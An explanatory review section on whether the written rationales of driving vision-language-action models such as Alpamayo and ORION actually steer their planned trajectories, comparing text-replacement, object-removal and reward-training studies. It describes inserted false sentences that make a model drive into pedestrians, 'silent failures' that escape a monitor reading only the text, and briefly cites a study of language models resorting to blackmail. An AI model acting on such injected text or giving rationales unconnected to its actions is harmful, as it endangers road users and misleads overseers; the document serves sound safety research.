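Another way to isolate the contribution of language is to keep the planner fixed and add text from outside. In *Seeing Is Not Steering*, Jain, Mahindrakar and colleagues (2026) froze a planner that proposes several candidate paths and had a separate vision-language model write facts about each scene, such as the colour of the traffic light and the free distance ahead. They trained two components to use these facts, one to rank the planner's candidate paths and one to replace its output stage. Adding the facts did not detectably improve driving with either component.

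They then tried a fixed rule that rejected any path that contradicted a fact the model had stated. On navhard, a difficult set of driving scenes, the rule raised the score by 2.4 points out of 100. As a control, they changed the path in the same scenes without using the facts. The rule's advantage over this control was 2.0 points, and the 95% confidence interval included zero. When exact facts from maps and annotations replaced the model's statements, the advantage was 3.6 points and the interval excluded zero. Correct facts can therefore improve this planner's driving when a rule rejects paths that contradict them, but it is uncertain whether the model's own statements were accurate enough to do so.

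Two other additions, a learned path scorer and a memory of the previous plan, used no stated facts and raised the score from 41.2 to 51.8. If Jain and colleagues had added everything at once and reported only the total, readers could have credited the language model with more than 10 points that it did not contribute.

Removing a rationale tests whether a model needs it, not whether the model uses it. A model that can plan equally well from the images and ego history alone may still choose a different manoeuvre when its rationale specifies one.

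## Replacing the text while the scene stays the same

Text replacement directly tests whether a model follows its rationale, because the text is the only input the experimenter changes.

### The procedure and its controls

After inserting the new text and decoding the trajectory again, the experimenter measures how far the trajectory has moved from the original. The insertion itself could move it, for instance if part of the old computation stays in memory. Experimenters check for this by reinserting the model's own rationale, which should reproduce the original trajectory. When Nguyen and colleagues did this, both Alpamayo models reproduced their trajectories exactly, and ORION reproduced its trajectory to within 2 millimetres. The match was worse in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (Trinh, Azam and colleagues, 2026), which replaced the reasoning of DeepThinkVLA, a model that controls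 a robot arm. Reinserting the model's own text changed its first movement by up to 0.024, about a quarter of that movement's largest component. The check covered only one situation, so it is unclear how much this affected the paper's results.

A model might also react to any change of wording, whatever the words mean. Manalu and colleagues therefore have a language model paraphrase each rationale without changing its meaning, and subtract the effect of the paraphrase:

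paired effect = D(edited, original) − D(paraphrased, original)

Here D is the ADE or FDE between two trajectories from the same scene and seed. If a false rationale moves the trajectory by 0.9 metres and a paraphrase moves it by 0.3 metres, the paired effect is 0.6 metres. A second language model labels the decision in each rationale to help confirm that edits meant to change the decision do change it.

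The subtraction can understate small effects. Suppose the paraphrase moves every point of the trajectory 0.3 metres to the left, and the false text moves every point the same distance left and 0.4 metres forward. The false text has then moved the trajectory 0.5 metres. Subtracting the paraphrase's 0.3 metres gives a paired effect of 0.2 metres, although the change in meaning accounts for 0.4.

ADE also doesn't measure the direction of a change. If the inserted text is an instruction to stop, a car that speeds up can get the same ADE as one that slows down. Nguyen and colleagues instead measure the signed change in how far the model plans to travel. This shows whether the response fits the text, but increases and decreases cancel out in the average.

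### ORION reacts to the words but not to their meaning

Nguyen and colleagues tested ORION on an empty street in the CARLA simulator, with the traffic light fixed on green. They chose a rationale that ORION had written on this route and that made it slow down, and inserted it at every step of a normal drive. The inserted rationale shortened the distance ORION planned to cover in the next three seconds at 81.9% of steps, by 0.437 metres on average. Shuffling its words at random gave almost the same result (81.4% of steps and 0.429 metres). They then replaced the whole text with repetitions of "depicts", a word that appears in all of ORION's rationales on this route. This shortened the planned distance at 90.4% of steps, by 0.846 metres on average.

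The last answer in the rationale that slowed the car was to keep speed and follow the lane because the road was clear. Texts with an explicit instruction to stop sped the car up. ORION planned to travel 0.187 metres further than before when the inserted text described a pedestrian blocking the lane, and 0.220 metres further when it described a red light. In closed-loop runs, each text raised the car's mean speed from 6.45 to about 8.2 metres per second.

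The length of the text affected ORION's plan more than its content did. Three repetitions of "depicts" lengthened the three-second plan by 0.232 metres, and 150 repetitions shortened it by 3.716 metres. The planning token apparently responds to features of the text such as its length.

The shuffling result is weak evidence by itself, because a model could still react to words like "stationary" or "braking" in any order. On a second, suburban route, shuffling also reduced the effect from 0.310 to 0.240 metres. But the planner sped up when the text was about a pedestrian in its lane, which a planner that understood the text would not do. Unfamiliar images can't explain the speeding up, since ORION learned to drive in CARLA.

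### Alpamayo 1.5 brakes for a car that isn't there

Alpamayo 1.5's plans changed in the direction the text called for. On the same empty street, Nguyen and colleagues inserted "Stop for the stationary car in the lane because it is blocking the lane." This shortened the model's plan for the next two seconds by an average of 0.391 metres. A similar sentence about a pedestrian shortened it by 0.346 metres, and an instruction to accelerate lengthened it by 0.083 metres.

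These changes to a single plan are small, but they add up when the car follows each plan and the experimenter keeps inserting the sentence. With the invented car in the text, the ego car had travelled 2.1 metres less than normal after two seconds, 10.2 metres less after four seconds and 20.1 metres less after 5.9 seconds (95% confidence interval 17.1 to 23.0). Each new plan starts from a lower speed, and the ego history shows the car braking, which probably leads to more braking.

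False text generated by the model itself may have had a similar effect. On the suburban route, Alpamayo 1.5 generated text about speed bumps and animals that did not exist, got stuck, and did not finish the route in any of four trials. It finished every time when an instruction to accelerate was inserted.

Alpamayo-R1 also responded in the right direction, but the sentence about a stationary car shortened its plan by only 0.066 metres, about a sixth of the effect in version 1.5. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the difference to reinforcement learning, although the backbone also changed between the two releases.

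### Collisions with obstacles in plain view

In the next experiment, Nguyen and colleagues placed an obstacle on the simulated road and continuously inserted the statement that the road was clear and the car should accelerate. Without this statement, Alpamayo 1.5 stopped for the obstacle every time. With it, the car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four runs and a pedestrian in the centre of the road in three of four, but it never hit a car stopped in the lane.

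Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the text can override what the cameras show when the obstacle is visually marginal, but not when it dominates the view. The difference between the pedestrian and car runs is unlikely to be chance. If a collision were equally likely in all 12 runs, the probability of all seven collisions occurring in the eight pedestrian runs would be 8/792, or about 1%. The difference between the kerb and the centre depends on a single run. A car also differs from a pedestrian in more than size, and the model may be worse at recognising CARLA's pedestrians, so visual prominence is a plausible but unproven explanation.

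The experiment shows that a sentence can make Alpamayo 1.5 drive into a pedestrian it would otherwise have stopped for. The model's rationale is therefore an input that can cause an accident, as well as a record for people to read. The experiment does not show how often this would happen without inserted text, because the inserted sentence was false at every step, whereas a mistake in the model's own text might last for only one or two. In ordinary CARLA runs, Alpamayo 1.5 failed to mention a pedestrian standing in its lane about a quarter of the time at 10 to 20 metres, but leaving out a pedestrian is not the same as writing that the road is clear.

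### Five edits to four models

Manalu and colleagues used recorded scenes from real roads and made five kinds of edit:

- deletion: no text at all
- filler: dots and line breaks, with the same number of tokens as the original
- swap: the decision sentence from another scene
- rewrite: a language model changes the decision, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right"
- negation: a fixed template contradicts the decision, for example by stating that there is no need to stop

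The table gives the paired effect of each edit as ADE in metres. The last column shows how far the trajectory moves when the cameras are blank. Manalu and colleagues use this distance as a scale for each model.

| Model and dataset | Deletion | Filler | Swap | Rewrite | Negation | Blank cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.450 | 0.393 | 0.012 | 0.196 | 0.016 | 2.37 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.667 | 0.440 | 0.112 | 0.261 | 0.037 | 2.58 |
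| ORION, DriveLM | 0.178 | 0.194 | 0.022 | −0.018 | 0.107 | 2.41 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.219 | 0.027 | 0.070 | 0.483 | 0.101 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo 1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.005 | 0.098 | 0.475 | 0.639 | 0.600 | 3.28 |

The largest effect on Alpamayo 1.5 came from the rewritten decision:

0.639 / 3.28 = 0.195

The false decision therefore moved the trajectory 19.5% as far as blanking the cameras did. All three edits that gave Alpamayo 1.5 a different decision had effects of similar size, which suggests that the model responds to the decision rather than to the particular wording. Alpamayo-R1 responded strongly to the rewrite but weakly to the swap and the negation, so its response seems to depend heavily on how the false decision is phrased.

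AutoVLA's trajectory moved most when the text was removed or replaced with dots. The meaning still had some influence, since the rewrite moved the trajectory by 8% of the camera effect on one dataset and 10% on the other. ORION responded no more to the rewrite than to a paraphrase. This fits the VLADriveBench result but is weaker evidence by itself, because these edits changed the justification that follows ORION's recommended action and may have left the recommendation unchanged. Nguyen and colleagues, by contrast, replaced all three of ORION's answers.

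Manalu and colleagues conclude that the text and the action are weakly coupled, but the 19.5% figure is hard to interpret. Blanking the cameras removes the road, the lane markings and every other vehicle, so even a model that followed its text closely might respond less to one changed sentence than to blank cameras.

It would be more informative to compare how far the trajectory moved with how far it would have moved if the model had fully followed the new text. A car travelling at 10 metres per second stops after 25 metres if it brakes steadily at 2 metres per second squared, but covers 64 metres in 6.4 seconds if it keeps its speed. Fully following a change from "stop" to "keep speed" would therefore move the end point by 39 metres. Fully following a change from a half-metre nudge to the left to one to the right would move the trajectory sideways by only 1 metre. The rewrite moved Alpamayo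 1.5's end point by 2.09 metres on average. That would be a small response if most of the edits concerned stopping and a large one if most concerned nudges, so the average alone cannot show how closely the model followed the new text.

### Able to steer, but not needed

Deleting Alpamayo 1.5's rationale moved its trajectory only 0.005 metres more than paraphrasing it did, but replacing it with false text moved the trajectory by up to 0.639 metres. These results are compatible because deletion tests whether the model needs the text to arrive at its trajectory, not whether the text can steer it.

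A simple formula shows how a model can be steerable by text it doesn't need. Suppose the planner takes a weighted average of the speed that fits the scene and the speed that fits the text:

planned speed = 0.8 × scene speed + 0.2 × text speed

When a pedestrian is at the crosswalk, the images imply a speed of 3 metres per second. The model's own rationale is about slowing for the pedestrian, so it implies the same speed, and the planned speed is 3. If the experimenter deletes the rationale and the planner uses only the scene, the planned speed is still 3. If the experimenter inserts a false text that implies a speed of 10, the planned speed is 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 10 = 4.4 metres per second.

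Alpamayo 1.5 may work roughly like this, with a rationale that mostly repeats what the decoder can already get from the images and ego history. That would also fit the finding on KITScenes LongTail that the model planned slightly better without its reasoning. But the 0.005 metres is an average, and the model may need its text in some uncommon scenes.

Because of this distinction, an experiment that only removes text can miss the text's influence. Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, propose such a measure, called the reasoning conditional contribution:

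contribution = log p(decision | scene, own text) − log p(decision | scene, padding)

Here the decision is the correct one from the dataset, and the padding is as long as the text it replaces. If the model gives the correct decision a probability of 0.95 with its text and 0.60 with padding, the contribution is log(0.95 / 0.60) = 0.46. Lin and colleagues take a value near zero to mean that the model does not use its reasoning. But Alpamayo 1.5 also responded little to filler (0.098 metres), and that does not mean a false sentence could not change its output.

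When text can change the car's action but isn't needed to produce it, it is hard to say whether the text explains why the car braked. The car would have braked for the pedestrian without the sentence, but with a false sentence it might have braked less or not at all.

### The test that found no effect

*CausalDriveBench* reports that contradictory rationales left Alpamayo 1.5's trajectory unchanged. The test used one scene, in which the car accelerates straight through a green light, and four models: Alpamayo 1.5, another driving model called OpenREAD, and the general-purpose models Qwen3-VL and Cosmos-Reason2. The experimenters replaced each model's rationale with five others. One described a pedestrian approaching the crosswalk, one described a light that had turned red, and the other three called for aggressive acceleration, a left turn and a right turn. They repeated the test without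 the camera images, without the ego history, and without either, then plotted the trajectories. If a model followed its rationale, the five trajectories should have diverged.

With the images available, no model's trajectories spread out. OpenREAD's trajectories began to spread when the images were missing and spread further when the ego history was missing too. The general-purpose models produced meaningless trajectories without images. Alpamayo 1.5's trajectories stayed together in every condition, and the paper concludes that its trajectory head never uses the rationale.

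A second analysis in the same paper can be relevant to this conclusion, but it doesn't replace any text. It compares the internal activations of Alpamayo 1.5 and Cosmos-Reason2 while both process the benchmark's questions. In Alpamayo's last ten layers, on three of the four question types, the activations vary along the equivalent of only 1.4 to 3.7 independent directions, compared with 43 to 58 in Cosmos-Reason2. This may help explain why Alpamayo 1.5 answers such questions badly, but the analysis doesn't measure whether a rationale affects the trajectory.

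### Three verdicts on Alpamayo 1.5

Nguyen and colleagues call the influence of Alpamayo 1.5's text strong, Manalu and colleagues call it weak, and *CausalDriveBench* finds none. The first two verdicts are closer than they sound. Nguyen and colleagues found that a false sentence shifted the planned position after two seconds by 0.39 metres. Under steady braking, such a shift grows with the square of time, so at the end of a 6.4-second trajectory it would be

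0.39 × (6.4 / 2)² = 4.0 metres

In the other study, rewriting the decision shifted the end point by 2.09 metres, about half as much. The comparison is rough because the texts and scenes differ, but the single-plan effects are of the same order of magnitude.

The images could account for much of the remaining difference. Alpamayo was trained on real roads, and Nguyen and colleagues caution that unfamiliar CARLA images probably weaken its vision and give the text more influence, so they treat their measured effects as an upper bound. They also tested on empty roads, where no visible obstacle could counteract the inserted sentence. The other study used real scenes, which often contained an obvious reason for the original decision.

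The verdicts also depend on how the effect is measured. The 20-metre gap after 5.9 seconds and the 19.5% of the camera effect are not directly comparable, because the first comes from repeated insertions in closed loop and the second from single plans. A score for discrete decisions can also make the text look more influential than a distance does, because it counts a wrong command as an error even if the resulting path would hardly differ. For example, when Lin and colleagues inserted incorrect reasoning into a model and kept the images fixed, its F1 score for navigation, which combines precision and recall, fell from 72.14% to 11.84%.

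*Breaking the Chain* (2026), a study of language models, suggests a measure that would be easier to compare across models. It checks how often the output follows from the written intermediate step, first with the model's own text and then after an edit. Suppose a driving model's trajectory matches the stated manoeuvre in 90% of scenes before the edit, but matches both before and after the edit in only 20%. The 70-point gap would show that the trajectory usually matches the model's own text but often fails to match the edited text. ORION would probably have a large gap, because its trajectory and text usually agree but it tends to speed up after an instruction to stop.

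Effects as small as those in the other two studies might not be visible in *CausalDriveBench*'s plots. A 0.39-metre shift at two seconds would grow to about 0.9 metres by the end of the benchmark's three-second trajectories. On a straight road, a car that brakes gently follows the same line as one that keeps its speed, so their plotted curves differ only in length. The lack of response to "turn left" and "turn right" is more informative, because turns would be easy to see. It suggests that the text cannot easily make Alpamayo 1.5 turn when the images and ego history show a car going straight, at least in this scene.

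The measure cannot explain why the text had no visible effect even when the model had neither images nor ego history. With so little other input, a model that responds to its text in two other studies should have responded here. The cause may be how the experimenters inserted the text or obtained the trajectory. For its main trajectory tests, *CausalDriveBench* prompts Alpamayo 1.5 to output only a list of coordinates in JSON, a text format for data. If the replacement test used the same format, the curves came from numbers the language model wrote and not from the action expert, whose trajectory the car would follow. The paper doesn't specify which output it plotted and reports no check in which the model's own rationale was reinserted.

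The benchmark also gives Alpamayo 1.5 unfamiliar input. The benchmark's images are half a second apart, whereas the model's four default frames span only 0.4 seconds.

Other results in *CausalDriveBench* suggest that words can affect Alpamayo 1.5's output. In 1,000 cases, the prompt described a hypothetical change to the scene, such as a pedestrian stepping onto the crosswalk, and the model had to produce a new trajectory. The trajectory stayed essentially the same in 34% of cases and changed in a suitable way in only 16.8%, so the model often responded badly to the description. A prompt is not a rationale, and some of the changes may come from the different task format, but these results are hard to reconcile with the idea that language has no effect on the trajectory.

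The number of scenes matters most in weighing the verdicts. A null result in one scene cannot outweigh an average effect across 349 real events and effects in the expected direction on two simulated routes. The evidence suggests that false text can change Alpamayo 1.5's speed, modestly in a single plan and sometimes dangerously if the text persists. The evidence that text can change its steering is much weaker.

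### What replacement cannot show

An inserted text may be unlike anything the model would write in that scene, so the model's response may reveal little about how it uses its own rationales. *Thought Branches* (2025) found this problem in language models placed in scenarios where they might resort to blackmail or whistleblowing. Inserting sentences that were handwritten, taken from other models or written by the same model in other contexts had little effect on how often this happened. The models often ignored these sentences or soon wrote something that overrode them. Having the model generate new sentences at the same point had much larger effects, with reductions of up to 100% for some kinds of sentence.

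A driving model has less opportunity to do this because it decodes the trajectory straight after the inserted text, but it could still give less weight to a sentence that clashes with the images. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane's lookup puzzles suggest that an edit can also exaggerate the text's influence. The test could therefore understate or overstate that influence, and nobody has measured the error for driving models.

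Trinh and colleagues replaced the reasoning using only text that the model itself would write. They gave DeepThinkVLA ten tasks in one tabletop scene and corrupted the instructions by changing object names, so that "turn on the stove" became "turn on the cream cheese box". They then inserted the reasoning that the model writes when given the correct instruction and the current image. This raised the success rate by 47.8 percentage points, to 38.0 points below the rate with correct instructions. Corrupting only the reasoning lowered the success rate by 20.8 points.

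The robot's camera image fits all ten tasks, so only language can determine which one it should do. On the road, the images often show the reason to brake, so the text should have less influence. A driving experiment could have the model write several rationales for the same scene with different seeds, then decode a trajectory from each with all other inputs fixed. These rationales would be the model's own, but they might all agree. If the model never writes that the road is clear when a pedestrian is in view, an experimenter would have to insert that sentence to learn how it affects the trajectory.

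When a sentence contains both a decision and a reason, replacing it may also not show which of the two affects the trajectory. "Stop for the pedestrian" and "Stop for the stationary car" had nearly the same effect on Alpamayo 1.5, as one would expect if the model responded only to the word "stop". The edits by Manalu and colleagues target the decision too. An experimenter could keep the decision and change only the reason, for example by naming a more distant red light instead of the pedestrian, and see whether the car stops in a different place. This would test whether the stated reason affects the trajectory, but not whether the pedestrian on the road made the model brake, because the pedestrian stays in the images throughout.

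## Changing the scene and comparing both outputs

To find out whether the pedestrian made the model brake, an experimenter can remove the pedestrian from the camera images, run the model again, and compare the new rationale and trajectory with the originals. If the car brakes as hard as before, the model didn't need to see the pedestrian to decide to brake, whatever reason it gave. If the new rationale still cites the pedestrian, the text does not depend on what the cameras show.

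### Removing the object named in the rationale

Manalu and colleagues ran this test on AutoVLA, Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo 1.5, using scenes from PhysicalAI-AV. They excluded DriveLM, and therefore ORION, because most DriveLM scenes had no single removable object that a model would name as the reason for its action. They changed only the images and kept the ego history, driving instructions and random seed the same.

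For each scene, the researchers took the key object from the model's own rationale, for example "the stopped truck". A detector located the object, and other software outlined it in every frame and camera view where it was visible. People then corrected the outlines. To choose an editing method, five annotators rated the results of three candidates on a five-point scale. ObjectClear scored highest, at 4.61, against 3.65 and 3.40 for the others. Besides the object, it removes shadows, reflections and glare that could otherwise reveal what was missing. The researchers discarded any case with a visible trace, such as the red glow of a removed vehicle's tail lights. This left 157 cases for Alpamayo 1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA.

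In all of these cases, the new rationale stopped citing the removed object. Some vision-language models would probably do worse. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (2025) reports that many models answered driving questions about as accurately with black images as with the real ones. *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* (Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar, 2026) found that six general-purpose models responded little to artificial fog, rain or snow, and gave confident driving decisions without any image. Still, object removal is an easy test, because a rationale can pass it by mentioning almost anything else in the scene.

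The trajectory did not always follow the new text. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5 first wrote that it would nudge right because of a stopped truck. After the truck was removed, it wrote that it would nudge left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but the trajectory stayed about the same. Manalu and colleagues found such cases by inspecting the outputs. They don't report how often the mismatch occurs or how far the removals moved the trajectories on average.

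### Reading the result of a removal

An unchanged trajectory is not always evidence against the rationale. Suppose the car ahead is braking while a pedestrian crosses, either would be reason enough to slow down, and the rationale mentions only the pedestrian. If the experimenter removes the pedestrian, the model should slow as before and may now write "Slow down for the lead vehicle". The original rationale was incomplete, but the pedestrian may still have been one of the model's reasons. The truck example is more serious because the stated manoeuvre changed as well as the stated reason.

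The ego history can also hide the effect of the edit. If the car has already slowed from 10 to 7 metres per second for the pedestrian, the history still shows braking even though the edited images show an empty crosswalk. A model that extends the car's recent motion will keep braking. Experimenters could reduce this problem by choosing moments just before the car reacts, as NVIDIA does for its training labels.

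When the trajectory does change, the experimenter has to rule out chance. In *What Do They See?*, Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026) removed every detected object, one at a time, from 210 nuScenes scenes and ran Alpamayo-R1 on the 3,062 edited images. They compared the trajectories but not the text. On average, removing a person moved the mean trajectory by 0.46 metres, removing a traffic light by 0.48 metres and removing a car by 0.35 metres.

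These effects depended heavily on the random seed. When Panda and colleagues ranked the objects in each scene by their effect, only 5.7% kept the same rank in all three runs, and 39.7% of the top three objects stayed in the top three. With about 15 objects per scene, random ranking would give roughly 0.5% and 4%. The rankings are therefore better than chance, but a single run is poor evidence about any one object. In one scene, the most influential object was a tennis racket. The model received only one still image from the front camera, so it may respond differently to normal video.

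A further control is to remove an object that should not affect the decision. Oh and Lee (2026) did this in *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*, with general-purpose models they had fine-tuned on accident videos to choose between stopping, slowing and keeping speed. Masking an irrelevant object changed the models' decisions about as often as masking one that had caused the accident. People changed their decisions only when the mask covered a cause.

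Manalu and colleagues removed only objects that the rationales named, so they had no unnamed object as a control. If removing a parked car from the roadside changed a driving model's trajectory as much as removing the pedestrian named in its rationale, the response to the pedestrian's removal would be weak evidence for the stated reason. The control object should be similar in size to the named one, because Panda and colleagues found that removing larger objects tended to have larger effects.

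### Adding a hazard

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* reports the opposite experiment, which adds a reason to act. The researchers took 66 driving scenes from Germany and used Gemini 3.1 Pro to paint in a hazard, such as a fire on the road, a vehicle driving the wrong way or a falling cyclist. This is a harder test of the rationale than removing something, because the new rationale has to respond to one particular object.

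Gemini also judged the responses. Alpamayo 1.5's text responded suitably in 16.9% of cases and its trajectory in 15.4%, but both responded, and did so consistently, in only 4.6% (about three scenes). In one scene with a cyclist, the model wrote that it would yield, but its trajectory steered without slowing.

If suitable responses in the text and the trajectory were independent, both would occur in 0.169 × 0.154 = 2.6% of scenes, or one or two. The three scenes where both occurred are too few to show that a suitable response in the text makes one in the trajectory more likely. The model may also handle real hazards better than these low rates suggest, because it had not been trained on AI-generated images.

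### Blurring the images

Mayumu and colleagues blurred Alpamayo-R1's front-camera frames and covered 10% of the image with a rectangle, without targeting any object, to imitate bad weather or a degraded sensor. They then sorted 265 valid runs by which output had changed.

| Text | Trajectory | Label in the paper | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed | Changed | Faithful | 221 (83.4%) |
| Same | Changed | Silent failure | 38 (14.3%) |
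| Changed | Same | Reason-only shift | 5 (1.9%) |
| Same | Same | Robust | 1 (0.4%) |

The label "faithful" is not justified, because both outputs would also change if the scene were a common cause of both and the text had no effect on the trajectory. The label also doesn't require the new text to fit the new trajectory. A run would still count as faithful if the text changed from "stop" to "keep speed" while the trajectory braked harder.

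Mayumu and colleagues consider silent failures the most dangerous outcome, because a monitor that reads only the text would miss them. The danger depends on how much the trajectory changes, but the paper does not state the threshold above which a trajectory counts as changed. With a low threshold, stopping 20 centimetres later for the same pedestrian would count as a silent failure, even though the rationale would not need to change.

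The experiment also has no baseline for how much the outputs vary without blur, although the text varied with the seed alone on 88 of the 100 clips. Each clip was run three times, giving three pairs of texts, and if the texts are not all the same, at least two pairs differ. The seed alone therefore changed the text in 59% to 88% of pairs. After blurring, the text differed from the original in 85.3% of runs. The paper doesn't specify whether these runs used new seeds. If they did, the blur may have had little effect on the text, but if they reused the old seeds, the blur probably caused most of the changes.

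The counts show almost no association between changes in the text and changes in the trajectory. The text changed in 221 of the 259 runs where the trajectory changed (85.3%) and in 5 of the 6 where it did not (83.3%). If the two kinds of change were unrelated, the expected number of silent failures would be

265 × (259 / 265) × (39 / 265) = 38.1

The actual number was 38. The silent-failure rate is therefore close to the rate at which the text stayed the same. But only six runs had an unchanged trajectory, which is too few to prove that changes in the text and the trajectory are unrelated. Counting only whether a trajectory changed also ignores how much it changed. *Lost in Fog* (Priyadershi, 2026) found that the trajectory tended to move much further when sensor disturbances changed Alpamayo-R1's text than when they left it unchanged.

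### A criterion that a recipe would meet

Two unconnected networks would meet Mayumu and colleagues' formal criterion, that I(R; T | X) should be close to zero. So would a model whose text has nothing to do with driving. Written out, the quantity is the average, over scenes and outputs, of

log [ p(R, T | X) / ( p(R | X) × p(T | X) ) ]

where R is the rationale, T the trajectory and X the scene. The reasoning behind it is that a faithful rationale comes from the scene, so it should add no information about the trajectory once the scene is known.

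If a model wrote a randomly chosen cooking recipe instead of a rationale, p(R, T | X) would equal p(R | X) × p(T | X). The fraction would be 1 and its logarithm 0, so the model would meet the criterion perfectly.

Suppose a traffic light turns yellow, and a second model writes "stop" in half of its runs and "keep going" in the other half, then always does what it wrote. The probability that it writes "stop" and brakes is 0.5, while the product of the separate probabilities is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The same holds for "keep going", so the result is log₂(0.5 / 0.25) = 1 bit, the maximum for two equally likely trajectories. This model fails the criterion even though its text completely determines the trajectory.

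A value above zero would be better evidence of a connection, since the text and the trajectory would vary together while the scene stays fixed, though both might still depend on the same random numbers. The value is always zero for a model that gives the same outputs every time for the same scene, so it can't show whether such a model uses its text.

Mayumu and colleagues support their framework by reporting that the trajectory error was 34.5% higher in runs with low fidelity scores (2.278 metres against 1.694). But they compare different scenes, and a difficult scene could make both the text and the trajectory worse.

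"Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?" defines faithfulness by intervention instead. If an experimenter overwrites "keep lane" with "turn right", the trajectory must turn right, and the scene must have no other route for restoring the original plan. The recipe would fail this test. Any model with full connection would also fail, however strongly its text affected the trajectory, because the definition requires a pure causal chain.

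### Asking models which objects matter

*CausalDriveBench* tests whether models can identify the causes in a scene by asking them questions. It sorts visible objects into three groups, illustrated by a car driving through an intersection:

- *active*: the car would be moving differently if the object had been absent for the past two seconds, as with the green light
- *dormant*: the object has no effect now, but one realistic change within half a second could give it one, as with a pedestrian beside the crosswalk who might step into the road
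- *distractor*: the object is visible but neither active nor dormant, as with a car parked on the shoulder

Nobody removed any of the objects, so the labels are judgements about the recorded drive. Claude Opus 4.6 generated the initial labels, and human reviewers corrected 46% of the 3,189 scene descriptions, mostly by changing an object's group.

The benchmark contains 7,285 questions, such as whether the car would still have gone ahead if the light had been red. Cosmos-Reason2, a general-purpose model, did best of the 13 models tested, with 70.6% correct, compared with 45.8% for guessing. Alpamayo 1.5 scored 36.9%, but a score below chance may have more to do with the answer format than with causal understanding, because the benchmark counts unreadable answers as wrong. The paper attributes ORION's score of 0% on multiple-choice questions to such a formatting problem.

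Answering these questions is also a different task from writing a rationale while driving. The question usually names the object, while a model writing a rationale has to pick one out of everything in view. A model trained to write one sentence about its next manoeuvre might answer hypothetical questions badly and still name the right reason for braking. A model that correctly answers that it would stop for a red light may also not apply that rule when it plans.

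The paper also compares each model's accuracy on the questions with its trajectory error in the original scenes. A strong link between good answers and good driving would give a correlation near −1, because lower error is better. The correlation across the 13 models was −0.1, which the paper takes as evidence that language and planning are decoupled. With only 13 models, however, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.5, so a moderate link is still possible. Even a strong correlation wouldn't show that the answers influence the driving, since a better-trained model might do both well.

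In the 1,000 cases that asked for a trajectory in a hypothetical situation, the images stayed the same. *CausalDriveBench* describes three ways in which models failed:

- frozen: the trajectory hardly changes
- wild-swerving: the trajectory changes far too much
- default-to-stop: the model falls back on a short, generic trajectory

The evidence is strongest for the first type. ORION's trajectory was essentially unchanged in 98.7% of cases. But when the prompt describes a pedestrian on the crosswalk and the cameras show an empty crosswalk, an unchanged trajectory may only mean that the model gives more weight to its cameras than to the prompt.

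The paper treats a sharp rise in error from the original scene to the hypothetical one as a sign of wild swerving. But a model that keeps its original plan will also have a large error if the reference trajectory now includes braking. The error of RecogDrive, another driving model, rose from 1.19 to 4.30 metres, although 89% of its trajectories were essentially unchanged.

It is similarly uncertain whether models default to stopping. The paper infers this from lower errors on counterfactual questions than in the original scenes, but it measures the counterfactual errors over at most two seconds and the original-scene errors over three. A model that misjudges the car's acceleration by a constant amount would have an average error about half as large over two seconds as over three, even if it never defaulted to stopping.

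The most successful model, WiseAD, changed its trajectory suitably in 48.7% of cases.

### How much of the effect passes through the text

Combining object removal with text replacement could also show how much of the pedestrian's effect on the trajectory passes through the rationale. The experimenter would remove the pedestrian but insert the rationale from the original scene, then compare the trajectory with one from a run in which the model writes its own rationale for the edited scene.

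Take the simple planner from the previous section, which gives the scene a weight of 0.8 and the text a weight of 0.2. The scene and the text both imply 3 metres per second with the pedestrian present and 10 without:

- original images, original text: 3 metres per second
- edited images, original text: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 3 = 8.6 metres per second
- edited images, new text: 10 metres per second

Removing the pedestrian raises the planned speed by 7 metres per second, of which 5.6 comes directly from the images and 1.4, or 20%, comes through the text. A small share through the text would mean that the rationale had little effect on the braking, but it would not make the rationale false, because the pedestrian would still be the reason the car braked.

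Manalu and colleagues had the edited images and a way to insert text, but they always let the model write a new rationale after an object was removed. An experiment that combined the edited images with the old rationale would need several seeds and a control object. Its result would be approximate, because the old rationale cites a pedestrian who is no longer in the images, and a model may respond differently to text that contradicts the images than to text that fits them.

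## Training the text and the action to agree

Imitation training does little to make a model's actions follow its text, and the rewards in Song and colleagues' reinforcement learning also did little. NVIDIA and several other groups have therefore added a reward for agreement between the text and the action. This can raise agreement, but it may not increase the text's influence on the trajectory.

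### How Alpamayo's reward works

In the method that *Alpamayo-R1* describes, the model generates several outputs for the same scene, each with a rationale and a trajectory. Each output receives a reward, and training makes the outputs with above-average rewards more likely:

advantage = reward of this output − average reward of the group

The reward has three parts. A large reasoning model grades the rationale from 0 to 5 by comparing it with the reference text. A trajectory term penalises distance from the human driver's path, collisions and jerky motion. The third part rewards consistency between the rationale and the trajectory. A rule-based program converts the trajectory into simple movements, such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left", and extracts the intended behaviour from the rationale. This part is 1 if the two match in both speed and steering, and 0 otherwise, including when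 the program can't find a recognisable decision in the text.

This rule ignores the stated reason, so "Slow down for the pedestrian" earns the point whenever the car slows down, even if there is no pedestrian.

NVIDIA tested the rewards on its model of 0.5 billion parameters:

| Training | Reasoning grade | Consistency | ADE | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 m | 6.9% |
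| Reasoning reward | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 m | 5.8% |
| Reasoning and consistency | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 m | 6.2% |
| Reasoning, consistency and safety | 4.4 | 0.83 | 1.94 m | 3.7% |

The advertised 37% improvement is the relative increase in the agreement score, from 0.62 to 0.85. If the score is the average of the 0-or-1 reward, mismatches fell from 38% of cases to 15%. But Nguyen and colleagues note that NVIDIA has not published how it measured agreement. If it used the same rule as the reward, the test shows that the model learned to satisfy that rule, which is weaker evidence than an independent measure would provide.

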